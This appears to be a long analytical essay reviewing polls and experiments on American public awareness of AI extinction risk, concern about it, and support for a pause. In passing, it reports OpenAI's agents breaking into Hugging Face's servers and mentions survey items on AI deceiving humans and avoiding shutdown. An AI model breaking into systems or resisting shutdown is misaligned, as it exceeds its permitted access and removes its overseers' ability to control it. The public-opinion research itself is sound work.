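| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
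| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect is modest, equivalent to about 28 in 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest did not move. It is still the best evidence in this field that extinction stories change minds at all. The effect appeared in two separate samples, and the control group rules out that people would have shifted anyway. However, some participants may have guessed the study's purpose. The result also doesn't show that the headlines would make anyone name AI unprompted, because the rating question mentions AI.

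Only one of the seven comparisons on immediate harms suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from them. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This difference narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after adjustment, and it didn't recur in the larger Study 3. If the two estimates are about equally precise, they average roughly −0.15 on a ten-point scale, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Several of the other results suggest, if anything, that reading about extinction makes people slightly more worried about everything AI does. Whichever headlines they had read, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely.

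So the claim that extinction stories make individual readers care less about present harms looks wrong, or at least the effect is small. Critics can still argue that these stories draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, notes that the experiments leave this question open. Experiments on readers also can't detect whether an editor moves a story about facial recognition off the front page to make room for one about extinction.

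### An hour of argument

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 people answered a survey both before and after the lecture.

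The median estimate of the probability of extinction, or of similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, rose from 50% to 70%. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, the smallest rise it could show. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

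People who had heard only a little about the risk changed their estimates most. Of these 15 people, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections, but two people are too few to need an explanation.

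This pattern would help explain why the same amount of coverage might have less effect as awareness spreads, since fewer people are new to the subject. The main weakness of the evidence is that the survey measured prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might well conclude that they hadn't known much before, which would create the same pattern even if familiarity made no difference.

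The audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares helped write up the results, there was no control group, and people who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. I am more confident that newcomers' views moved than that they moved by 12 points, and I wouldn't apply either number to the general public.

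### How long the effects last

None of these experiments on AI risk included a follow-up weeks or months later. Otto Barten's estimate that about half of the effect persists comes from earlier research.

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, ran two randomized experiments with five op-eds. Reading one shifted opinion on its subject by 10 to 20 percentage points. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that the gap between readers and non-readers closed by about half in the first ten days and then hardly changed up to day 30.

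Later studies of political persuasion by chatbots found that the effect faded somewhat faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a conversation, usually closer to 10. About 14% of the chatbot's effect remained, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

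If one article raised the share who name AI from 8% to 45%, as in the Observatory's first study, and the effect faded at these rates, between 21% and 27% would name AI after a month and about 13% after ten months. A single burst of publicity could therefore reach a large part of the country yet barely show up in a survey a year later, which would fit the small rise between April 2023 and April 2024. This is only an illustration, since the studies behind these rates all measured opinions on other subjects. An open question might be more sensitive to forgetting, because people have to think of AI by themselves. But coverage repeats, and a person who reads about the risk every month may never have time to forget it.

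It also matters why effects fade. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* lists three possible reasons: people say what they think researchers want to hear right after reading, they forget what they read, or they come across opposing messages. If people forget, reminders should help. If they were only saying what researchers wanted to hear, the effect was small to begin with, and the immediate results in this field overstate it. A follow-up survey would be the most useful addition to the Observatory's experiments, and it would be cheap because Prolific lets researchers contact the same people again.

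### Which features of a message matter

Showing why one message works better than another is much harder than showing that messages work. The researcher has to change one feature and keep everything else the same, but most of these studies compared items that differed in many ways.

The Observatory's first study found that videos raised likelihood estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, with odds of less than 1 in 100 that this was luck. But that calculation treats every participant as separate evidence, when the study compared only a handful of videos with a handful of articles. One very good CNN clip could have produced most of the difference. Across both studies, longer articles tended to do better, as did longer videos to a lesser extent. There were exceptions, including a Washington Post article that did much worse than a Salon article of about the same length.

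The case for trusted outlets is slightly better. Among seven groups of 50, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 19 points between the best and the worst, so the gap between the Economist and Fox News isn't remarkable in itself. But both Fox News items did badly, and together they trail the other five by at least 15 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so they probably did work less well on those people. Trust may not be the reason, because the items also differed in content and speakers, and the two Time articles produced very different rises in likelihood. Unweighted Prolific samples also lean liberal, and a conservative audience might have reacted the opposite way. To test trust itself, researchers would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names.

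Famous or expert messengers have a poor record. Some readers credited the success of the CNN video to Stephen Hawking, but another reader pointed out in the comments on Otto Barten's post that most of it was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had no unusual effect. In the test by AI Impacts, the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk. As one reader sensibly suggested, the argument may have reassured participants, because it mentioned that experts give extinction a probability of around 5%, while participants had started from an average of 24%.

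Fearful messages raise perceived risk, and the evidence here is better because the researcher assigned the messages at random. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised risk ratings the most, followed by the mixed one. In the control group, 2% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. With about 300 people per group, that gap is nearly four standard errors.

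Readers found the fearful article less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, the hopeful one slightly more than the others, though the differences could be due to chance. Roniger's analysis suggests that the hopeful article's readers were more convinced that regulation would work. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause the most. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people somewhat more likely to say that they would read up on the risks or talk about them, but nobody checked whether they did.

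Roniger acknowledges that each emotional tone was represented by only one article and that the articles differed in more than tone, so the fearful one may have been more effective for some other reason. Part of the analysis was also exploratory. The finding that a frightening article raises perceived risk is fairly secure, but the explanations of what leads people to support regulation are closer to hypotheses.

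Vivid stories also seem to raise concern about AI risks. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics. Both versions raised concern, but the stories about a victim raised it more, and readers rated them as more vivid. Guessing and repetition should affect both versions about equally, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than the rise in either. The most effective story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that was made up.

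It's less clear how to apply this to extinction, which has no victims yet and would leave no survivors to describe it. A newer method has the same problem. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people work with an AI system to write a story about their own lives in which a policy risk had come true. The risk then felt closer to them than to people who read an ordinary description, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The topics were cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites. Most people can imagine a day without GPS, but a story about their own extinction could only cover the weeks before it.

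Real events may be the most persuasive part of a message, although the evidence is only qualitative. In focus groups in late July 2026, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both liberals and conservatives then took future catastrophe much more seriously. Many participants brought up science-fiction films, which the new script had mentioned.

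The August script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and the groups were made up of different people and met in a month with more news about AI. A better test would tell a random half of a large sample about the break-out and the other half about the executives' warnings. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-out before they came. If they were at all typical, this is one more reason to doubt that the break-out caused much of the latest rise in national awareness.

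## How awareness relates to concern

In August 2026, 34% of the Existential Risk Observatory's American sample named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. A month later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. On the face of it, more than half of the people with this concern don't name AI when asked what could cause human extinction.

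The real gap is probably smaller. September's warnings from AI company staff came between the two surveys, and Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to than the one YouGov has used since 2023, which asks about AI causing the end of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about this in the latest wave. The national figure is therefore probably around half, which is 15 to 20 points above the Observatory's 34%. In April 2023 the equivalent figures were 46% and 12%, a gap of 34 points. The main puzzle is why so many people already said they were concerned in 2023, when so few thought of AI unprompted.

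### What the pollsters asked

Monmouth University Poll (2023) has the oldest figures. Monmouth asked Americans in April 2015 and January 2023 how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%. The margin of error in 2023 was 5.7 points after allowing for weighting. If the 2015 sample needed as much weighting, the rise is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

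YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race on Earth, without the qualifier "could eventually". MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reports that 36% were concerned in late 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. If the March and June samples were about the same size, the rise between them is about two standard errors.

Other pollsters asked different questions. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity at some point in the future. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) asked about AI "dominating humans", an outcome humans could survive. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the American answers to the question Public First asked in six countries for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*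 (2026) asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival". That poll's sample size and dates appear in Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | April 2015 | 1,005 | Threat to the existence of the human race | 16% very worried, 28% somewhat |
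| Monmouth University Poll | 26–30 January 2023 | 805 | The same | 25% very worried, 30% somewhat |
| YouGov | Early April 2023 | 20,810 | End of the human race | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | The same | 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat |
| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | March 2025 | not stated | The same | 37% very or somewhat concerned |
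| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | The same | 16% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| Verasight | 30 July – 4 August 2025 | 1,509 | AI dominating humans | 21% extremely concerned, 20% very, 28% somewhat |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 | AI will destroy humanity | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat |
| The Argument | 29 May – 3 June 2026 | 3,008 | Human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
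| Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | Potential threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend. If they could, the share of Americans who think AI will probably wipe out humanity would have fallen from 53% in October 2025 to 27% in early June 2026, then risen to 63% in September if a "moderate" risk counts. Over the same months, the Observatory recorded a steady increase in the share who named AI.

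The answer options explain part of the difference. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% called the destruction of humanity likely and 47% called it unlikely, so nobody was recorded as unsure. On the previous question, about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, 13% had chosen "not sure". Some of them probably ended up in the 53% because they had to pick a side. Verasight offered three degrees of concern and only one answer for people who weren't concerned, so anyone who chose a middling answer counted as concerned. Counting only those who were very or extremely concerned would reduce Verasight's figure from 69% to 41%.

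Even within one population, the relationship between age and concern can reverse from one pollster to another. In Monmouth's poll of January 2023, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. Less than three months later, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth's age gap is only about two standard errors, but YouGov's is much too large to be due to chance. Monmouth interviewed a random sample by telephone, while YouGov surveyed an online panel. Either the method or the wording must have strongly affected some people's answers.

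Not every change in how a poll asks about concern affects the result, though. YouGov's first poll, in April 2023, asked about concern straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained that this had frightened people. In the second poll, YouGov moved the "profound risks" question later, added eight other threats, and asked about concern only if people hadn't called extinction by AI impossible. The level of concern was 46% in both polls.

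### Concern did not rise in step with awareness

YouGov's figures are the best ones to compare with the Observatory's because YouGov has repeated its question. Concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% at the end of 2024, a drop of about five standard errors after a rough allowance for weighting. Unprompted awareness didn't fall in that period. It was 12% at the start, 15% a year later and 24% by December 2025.

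One possible reason is that the first poll came within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Concern may rise quickly after warnings in the news and then fade, while people still remember the idea that AI could end humanity. This could also explain the rise after March 2025 if something in the news caused it, but YouGov doesn't identify a cause.

Concern has risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023, when 42% were concerned, but has hardly changed among conservatives, 45% of whom were concerned that year. Public First found a smaller divide in September 2026. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The groups differed on the next answer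 down, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. Party therefore seems to matter more among people who are less convinced of the danger.

General unease about AI has followed yet another trend. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
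|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned share rose by 14 points. It then stayed level, while the share naming AI as a cause of extinction nearly tripled between April 2023 and August 2026. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the break-out of its agents, so its results don't reflect the summer's news. But awareness had already doubled by December 2025, and Pew found no matching rise in concern.

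Fear of extinction can't account for much of the jump in concern in 2023. The share who named AI rose by only about five points between December 2022 and April 2023, so most of the newly concerned people must have been thinking of other things, or at least ranked other threats higher. People became uneasy about AI first, and the idea of extinction spread later among those who were already uneasy. Overall concern has been flat since then, but attitudes may still have changed. Pew's question measures a balance, so someone who becomes both more worried and more impressed gives the same answer as before. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also reports that concern among young adults has kept rising, along with worry about jobs.

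A third kind of question is about worry in daily life. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *Pulse 2024*, surveyed 4,890 American adults for Rethink Priorities between July and September 2024 and found that 60% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives, down from 72% in April 2023. A randomly chosen adult from the 2024 survey would be more worried than one from the 2023 survey 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Everyday worry therefore rose modestly while YouGov's figure for extinction fell by ten points over roughly the same period, so the added worry probably wasn't about extinction.

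### How likely people think it is

A terrible outcome is worth worrying about even when it is improbable, so people can be concerned about a risk without thinking it likely. In another 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15%, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. Someone who gives that estimate could consistently add to the high figures in polls on concern and the low figures in polls on likelihood.

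But the most common answer in that survey was about 1%, so the median doesn't represent a typical answer. The survey is better evidence that many people don't rule out extinction than that half the country puts the chance at 15% or more.

Answers also depend on the question's time limit. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In YouGov's poll of the same month, which set no time limit, 44% called it at least somewhat likely. The time limit doesn't explain the whole difference, because "somewhat" is weaker than "moderately", but some of YouGov's respondents may well have been thinking of the distant future. The Observatory's open question covers only 100 years, which excludes anything later.

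Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people were hiding their views. It asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people who are embarrassed about a belief will still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who reported the belief themselves. This is weak support for Elsey and Moss's suggestion that some people feel silly writing "AI" in an open answer, because respondents may instead overestimate how worried others are. Rethink Priorities said it couldn't separate the two explanations.

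### Why some people reject the warning

Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction and 26% disagreed. It then asked a second sample whether they agreed with the statement and why. In that sample, 31% disagreed, and researchers coded the explanations of these roughly 340 people.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
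| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Only about 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and about 10 dismissed the idea as science fiction. Others may have thought so without writing it, but the typical objection was that war, pandemics and above all climate change were worse or more urgent. Among people who disagreed, 43% of younger ones gave this reason, compared with 28% of older ones.

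The statement's wording partly explains that reply, since it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI is a serious danger but a smaller one than nuclear war has good reason to disagree with the statement. Rethink Priorities noted that such people might still support action on AI, and that comparisons with other threats could provoke a backlash. Some respondents who denied the risk of extinction also wanted careful monitoring of AI, or feared what governments would do with it.

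The respondents who wrote that AI wasn't a threat *yet* are the most interesting group, given what came later. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that everyone was still here 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to reliably take down a text message. Many seemed to think that because AI was too weak to be dangerous in 2023, nobody needed to prepare for a stronger version. These objections depend on the state of the technology, and AI agents that break into another company's servers undermine them more than any argument would. If asked again today, some of these people would surely have dropped the objection. This could be one way that better AI has raised awareness, but only repeating the survey could confirm it.

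About 9% believed that people would stay in control, often because they thought a computer does only what someone has programmed it to do. This idea of programming is wrong for modern AI, because developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. The survey doesn't show whether correcting the mistake would change anyone's mind about the risk.

### Does the question create the concern?

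People will answer poll questions about things they have never considered, and Monmouth's 2015 poll is an example. In it, 30% of respondents had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". The interviewer explained the term and asked whether thinking machines would hurt jobs. When respondents were then asked how worried they were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, only 1% of the sample said they didn't know. At least 29% of the sample therefore gave an opinion on this risk despite not having heard the term before the interview.

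Those people didn't necessarily say they were worried, so the result doesn't show how much the question inflated the 44%, only that people can give such answers without having thought about the issue before. By 2023 only 9% hadn't heard of AI, but many more had presumably never connected it with extinction.

A separate YouGov survey also suggests that naming a specific threat produces some of the concern about it. In that survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, about the same share as for AI alone in June 2025. Technology includes AI, and arguably nuclear weapons, so concern about it should have been at least as high as for AI and probably much higher. YouGov similarly found that people worry less about extinction in general than about particular causes of it.

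The question can't have produced all of this concern, though. Liberals and conservatives read the same words in every wave, yet concern rose by 19 points among liberals and didn't change among conservatives. Liberals may have read more about the risk since 2023, or they may have noticed that President Trump plays it down and taken the opposite side.

### Do people agree with whatever they are asked?

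Some respondents tend to say yes regardless of the question, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. The Yahoo/YouGov poll shows signs of this, because a majority of respondents called each of its five predictions about AI likely.

| Prediction | Likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
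| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced to control. These views don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI less intelligent than a human could still be impossible to control, but few respondents can have meant that. 47% of the same respondents had just said that AI's effect on humanity as a whole would be "mostly negative", so at least 6% considered it likely that AI would destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly negative.

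Nobody has published how many people called all five outcomes likely, but suppose it was 24% of the sample. Excluding them would lower the share who predicted the destruction of humanity from 53% to 38% (29 of the remaining 76 in every 100 people).

YouGov's April 2023 poll provides a better estimate of how much the tendency to agree raises reported concern. A person who automatically expresses concern would have done so about all nine threats, including an alien invasion, and only 10% of respondents did. Excluding them would lower concern about AI from 46% to 40%. Milder forms of acquiescence could add to that effect, but the tendency to agree can explain only a small part of a 34-point gap.

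The *Pulse 2024* data also count against automatic agreement as a general explanation. People who agreed that advanced AI could seriously endanger humanity also tended to agree that ethical problems such as biased algorithms deserved more attention than speculative harms (a correlation of 0.49), although the two statements are in tension. Automatic agreement would produce that result, but it would also make the same people agree that AI development should speed up. They tended to disagree, with correlations of −0.34 and −0.18 between that statement and the other two. Most of these respondents apparently had a real, if vague, view that AI was dangerous.

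### Do people need a reminder?

Another possibility is that people already worry about AI but don't think of it until someone mentions it. The fivefold rise in unprompted awareness would then be mostly a change in what comes to mind. Monmouth's figures fit this account, since 55% were worried in January 2023, a month after only 7% of the Observatory's sample had named AI. The shrinking gap between YouGov's figures and the Observatory's also fits. If everyone who named AI was also concerned, about 73% of concerned Americans didn't name it in April 2023. That share had fallen to about half by June 2025, assuming a straight line between the Observatory's waves.

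In Britain, 9% of respondents named AI in an open question and 17% picked it from a list, which also suggests that people are more likely to choose AI when reminded of it.

But the American version of the list, from YouGov, shows that a reminder has little effect by itself. Only 16% chose AI from it in August 2025, even though AI was on the screen. Two months earlier, 43% of another sample from the same panel had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Even if everyone who chose AI was concerned about it, more than six in ten concerned people did not choose it. They can't all have run out of choices, because respondents who chose any threats chose 2.3 on average, which means at least a third of those respondents could have chosen another.

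### AI as the fourth or fifth worry

The list does fit the idea that most people who are concerned about AI consider it less likely than other dangers to end humanity. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change, all higher than the share concerned about AI. Across all nine threats, respondents were concerned about an average of 4.2. Excluding the 17% who weren't concerned about any, the average was about five.

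Someone with five worries can name only three of them in a survey that allows three answers. If people concerned about AI had picked three of their five worries at random, about 28% of Americans would have named AI that month instead of 46%. The Observatory found 12%, but people don't pick at random, and they rarely rank AI first. When Rethink Priorities asked its April 2023 sample for the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, the lowest figure for any of the five specific causes listed.

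A person also needs much less conviction to be "somewhat concerned" about a threat than to rank it among the most likely ones. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents asked about their concern may be answering how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. If they are answering how bad it would be, they should all be very concerned about every cause of extinction. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", requires even less conviction, since a threat can fail. Its respondents also may not have been thinking mainly of AI out of control. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but harm to people covers everything from a car crash to extinction.

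Ranking and the low bar for concern probably explain most of the gap, because only they also account for the 16% on YouGov's list. Not thinking of AI must also have contributed, especially in 2023, because otherwise the Observatory's figure could hardly have risen so much while concern on YouGov's question changed so little. The effect of answering without a real opinion is harder to estimate, but it is most likely to affect people who say they are somewhat concerned. The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned may therefore be a better measure of settled worry than the 73%.

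### Awareness and concern in the same people

All of these comparisons are between different samples. If 34% of Americans name AI and 73% are concerned about it, the share who both name it and are concerned could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. The published percentages are therefore consistent with almost everyone who names AI being concerned about it, or only about one in five.

Several surveys have asked people both how concerned they are and how much they have heard or know about AI, with mixed results. Monmouth found about the same level of worry among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI as among those who had heard little or nothing. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. That difference may arise because people who claim to know a great deal about a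 subject give stronger answers in general. These questions also measure familiarity with AI, which is different from having heard that it could end humanity.

Future of Life Institute (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it themselves. High scorers were more likely than others to consider the risks of advanced AI a good reason not to develop it. But some questions were about whether AI could deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and "yes" counted as correct. Someone who assumes the worst about AI would get those questions right without knowing anything, so part of the link between knowledge and concern comes from the choice of questions.

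In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities compared respondents' everyday worry about AI with their other beliefs about it. Expecting extinction was more strongly associated with worry than expecting AI to become smarter than people, and expecting AI to do more harm than good had a stronger association than either. As possible explanations, Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction, and that people worry more about problems they can act on. It also acknowledged that a general question about harm may capture every kind of concern, which would make its association with worry look stronger.

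The data needed to answer the question may already exist. The Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 experiment included both the open question and a rating of concern, but the Observatory published only each group's average rating. About 43 of the 350 participants had named AI before reading or watching anything. If ratings varied by about three points from person to person, comparing those 43 with the other 307 could detect a difference in concern as small as about one point. A researcher could request the data and make this comparison.

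## How awareness relates to support for mandatory regulation

The Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 experiment is the only study that measured support for a mandatory pause in the same people before and after they learned of the risk. The American participants said whether AI companies should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and whether the US government should impose such a pause if the companies didn't act quickly.

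| Question | Answer | Before the news item | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the companies pause? | Yes | 24% | 39% |
| | Yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
| Should the government impose a pause? | Yes | 22% | 35% |
| | Yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

The share answering "maybe" to a government pause was 34% both times, while the share answering "no" fell from 44% to 31%. Some people presumably moved from "no" to "maybe" and about as many from "maybe" to "yes". The Observatory reports 300 participants, but it lists seven items with 50 people each, which would make 350. With either number, the 13-point rise in "yes" is too large to be due to chance, because it would be about five standard errors even if a quarter of the participants had switched to or from "yes".

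### What the news items argued for

Like the awareness results, these come from an experiment without a control group. Another problem is that several of the items made the case for a pause. In the CNN interview, Stuart Russell argued that AI experiments must stop, and the CNBC item called for a six-month pause in almost the same words as the survey question. After those two items, 44% and 52% said yes to a government pause, the highest shares of any group. The other five groups must have averaged about 30%. If they also started at 22%, their support rose by 8 points, compared with 13 across all seven groups. One of the five read Time's article on shutting AI down, so even 8 points is probably too high for the effect of learning about the risk alone.

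The Observatory also highlights that, among people who wanted the companies to pause, the share who also wanted the government to enforce it rose from 70% to 80% after the news items. The share rose because many more people wanted a pause at all, and nearly all of the increase came from people who wanted it from both the companies and the government. The items don't appear to have persuaded people that voluntary action wasn't enough, because the group who wanted a pause but didn't clearly want the government to impose it didn't shrink. That group was about 7% of the sample beforehand (24% wanted the companies to pause, and 70% of those wanted the government to enforce it) and about 8% afterwards.

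Fox News was the exception, since fewer people supported a pause after its item than before. Yet the Fox article and video raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by 4 and 8 points respectively. People can therefore come to see a risk as more likely without supporting a pause more. The video was about the White House responding to concerns over AI, and it may have reassured some viewers that the government was already dealing with the problem. With 50 people in a group, though, a small fall could also be due to chance.

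Participants also rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points after the CNN interview and one of the Time articles, and by 0.1 and 0.3 after the Fox items. These ratings don't measure support for a pause, since people who are likely to vote may vote against it.

### From 56% to 66%

PauseAI cites the Observatory for the claim that US support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%, alongside the rise in awareness from 7% to 15%. The 56% is the April 2023 figure from before respondents had seen a news item, and it combines the 22% who said "yes" with those who said "maybe".

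PauseAI doesn't specify whether the 66% also includes "maybe", but it almost certainly does. If it didn't, the share of Americans who said yes would have tripled in a year when unprompted awareness rose by less than three points and concern about extinction, if anything, fell. Assuming that both figures include "maybe" and that the 2024 sample was 300 people, the share of Americans who were at least open to a mandatory pause rose from 56% to 66%, a change of about 2.6 standard errors, so the rise is probably real. But if "yes" made up the same part of the total as in 2023, about 26% firmly supported a pause in 2024.

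Most of the support for a pause can't have rested on unprompted awareness. Whatever the 66% in favour includes, it is far higher than the 15% who named AI as a possible cause of extinction. Even if everyone who named AI supported a pause, 51 of every 66 supporters, or 77%, had not named it. If those who named AI were as likely as other respondents to support a pause, the share would be 85%.

The conclusion is less secure for firm supporters. In April 2023, before the news items, 22% said yes and 12.3% named AI, so at least 44% of those who said yes hadn't named it. The share would be that low only if everyone who named AI also said yes. If half of them did, it would be 72%.

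The 77% shows that most supporters didn't name AI among their top three extinction risks, but they may still have been influenced by warnings they had heard. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In it, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing, so everyone who held that view could also have followed the news.

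The Observatory could partly answer this question with its own data. Otto Barten wrote in December 2025 that people who are aware of the risk, "and even part of those who are unaware", often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause. This implies that support is higher among people who are aware, but he gave no percentages for either group.

### Standards, slowdowns and bans

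Americans largely agree that AI companies should have to meet safety standards, but they are divided over how fast development should go. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked what American companies should do about the pace of development, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to an Egyptian report on the poll, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Earlier that month, CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and made this its headline.

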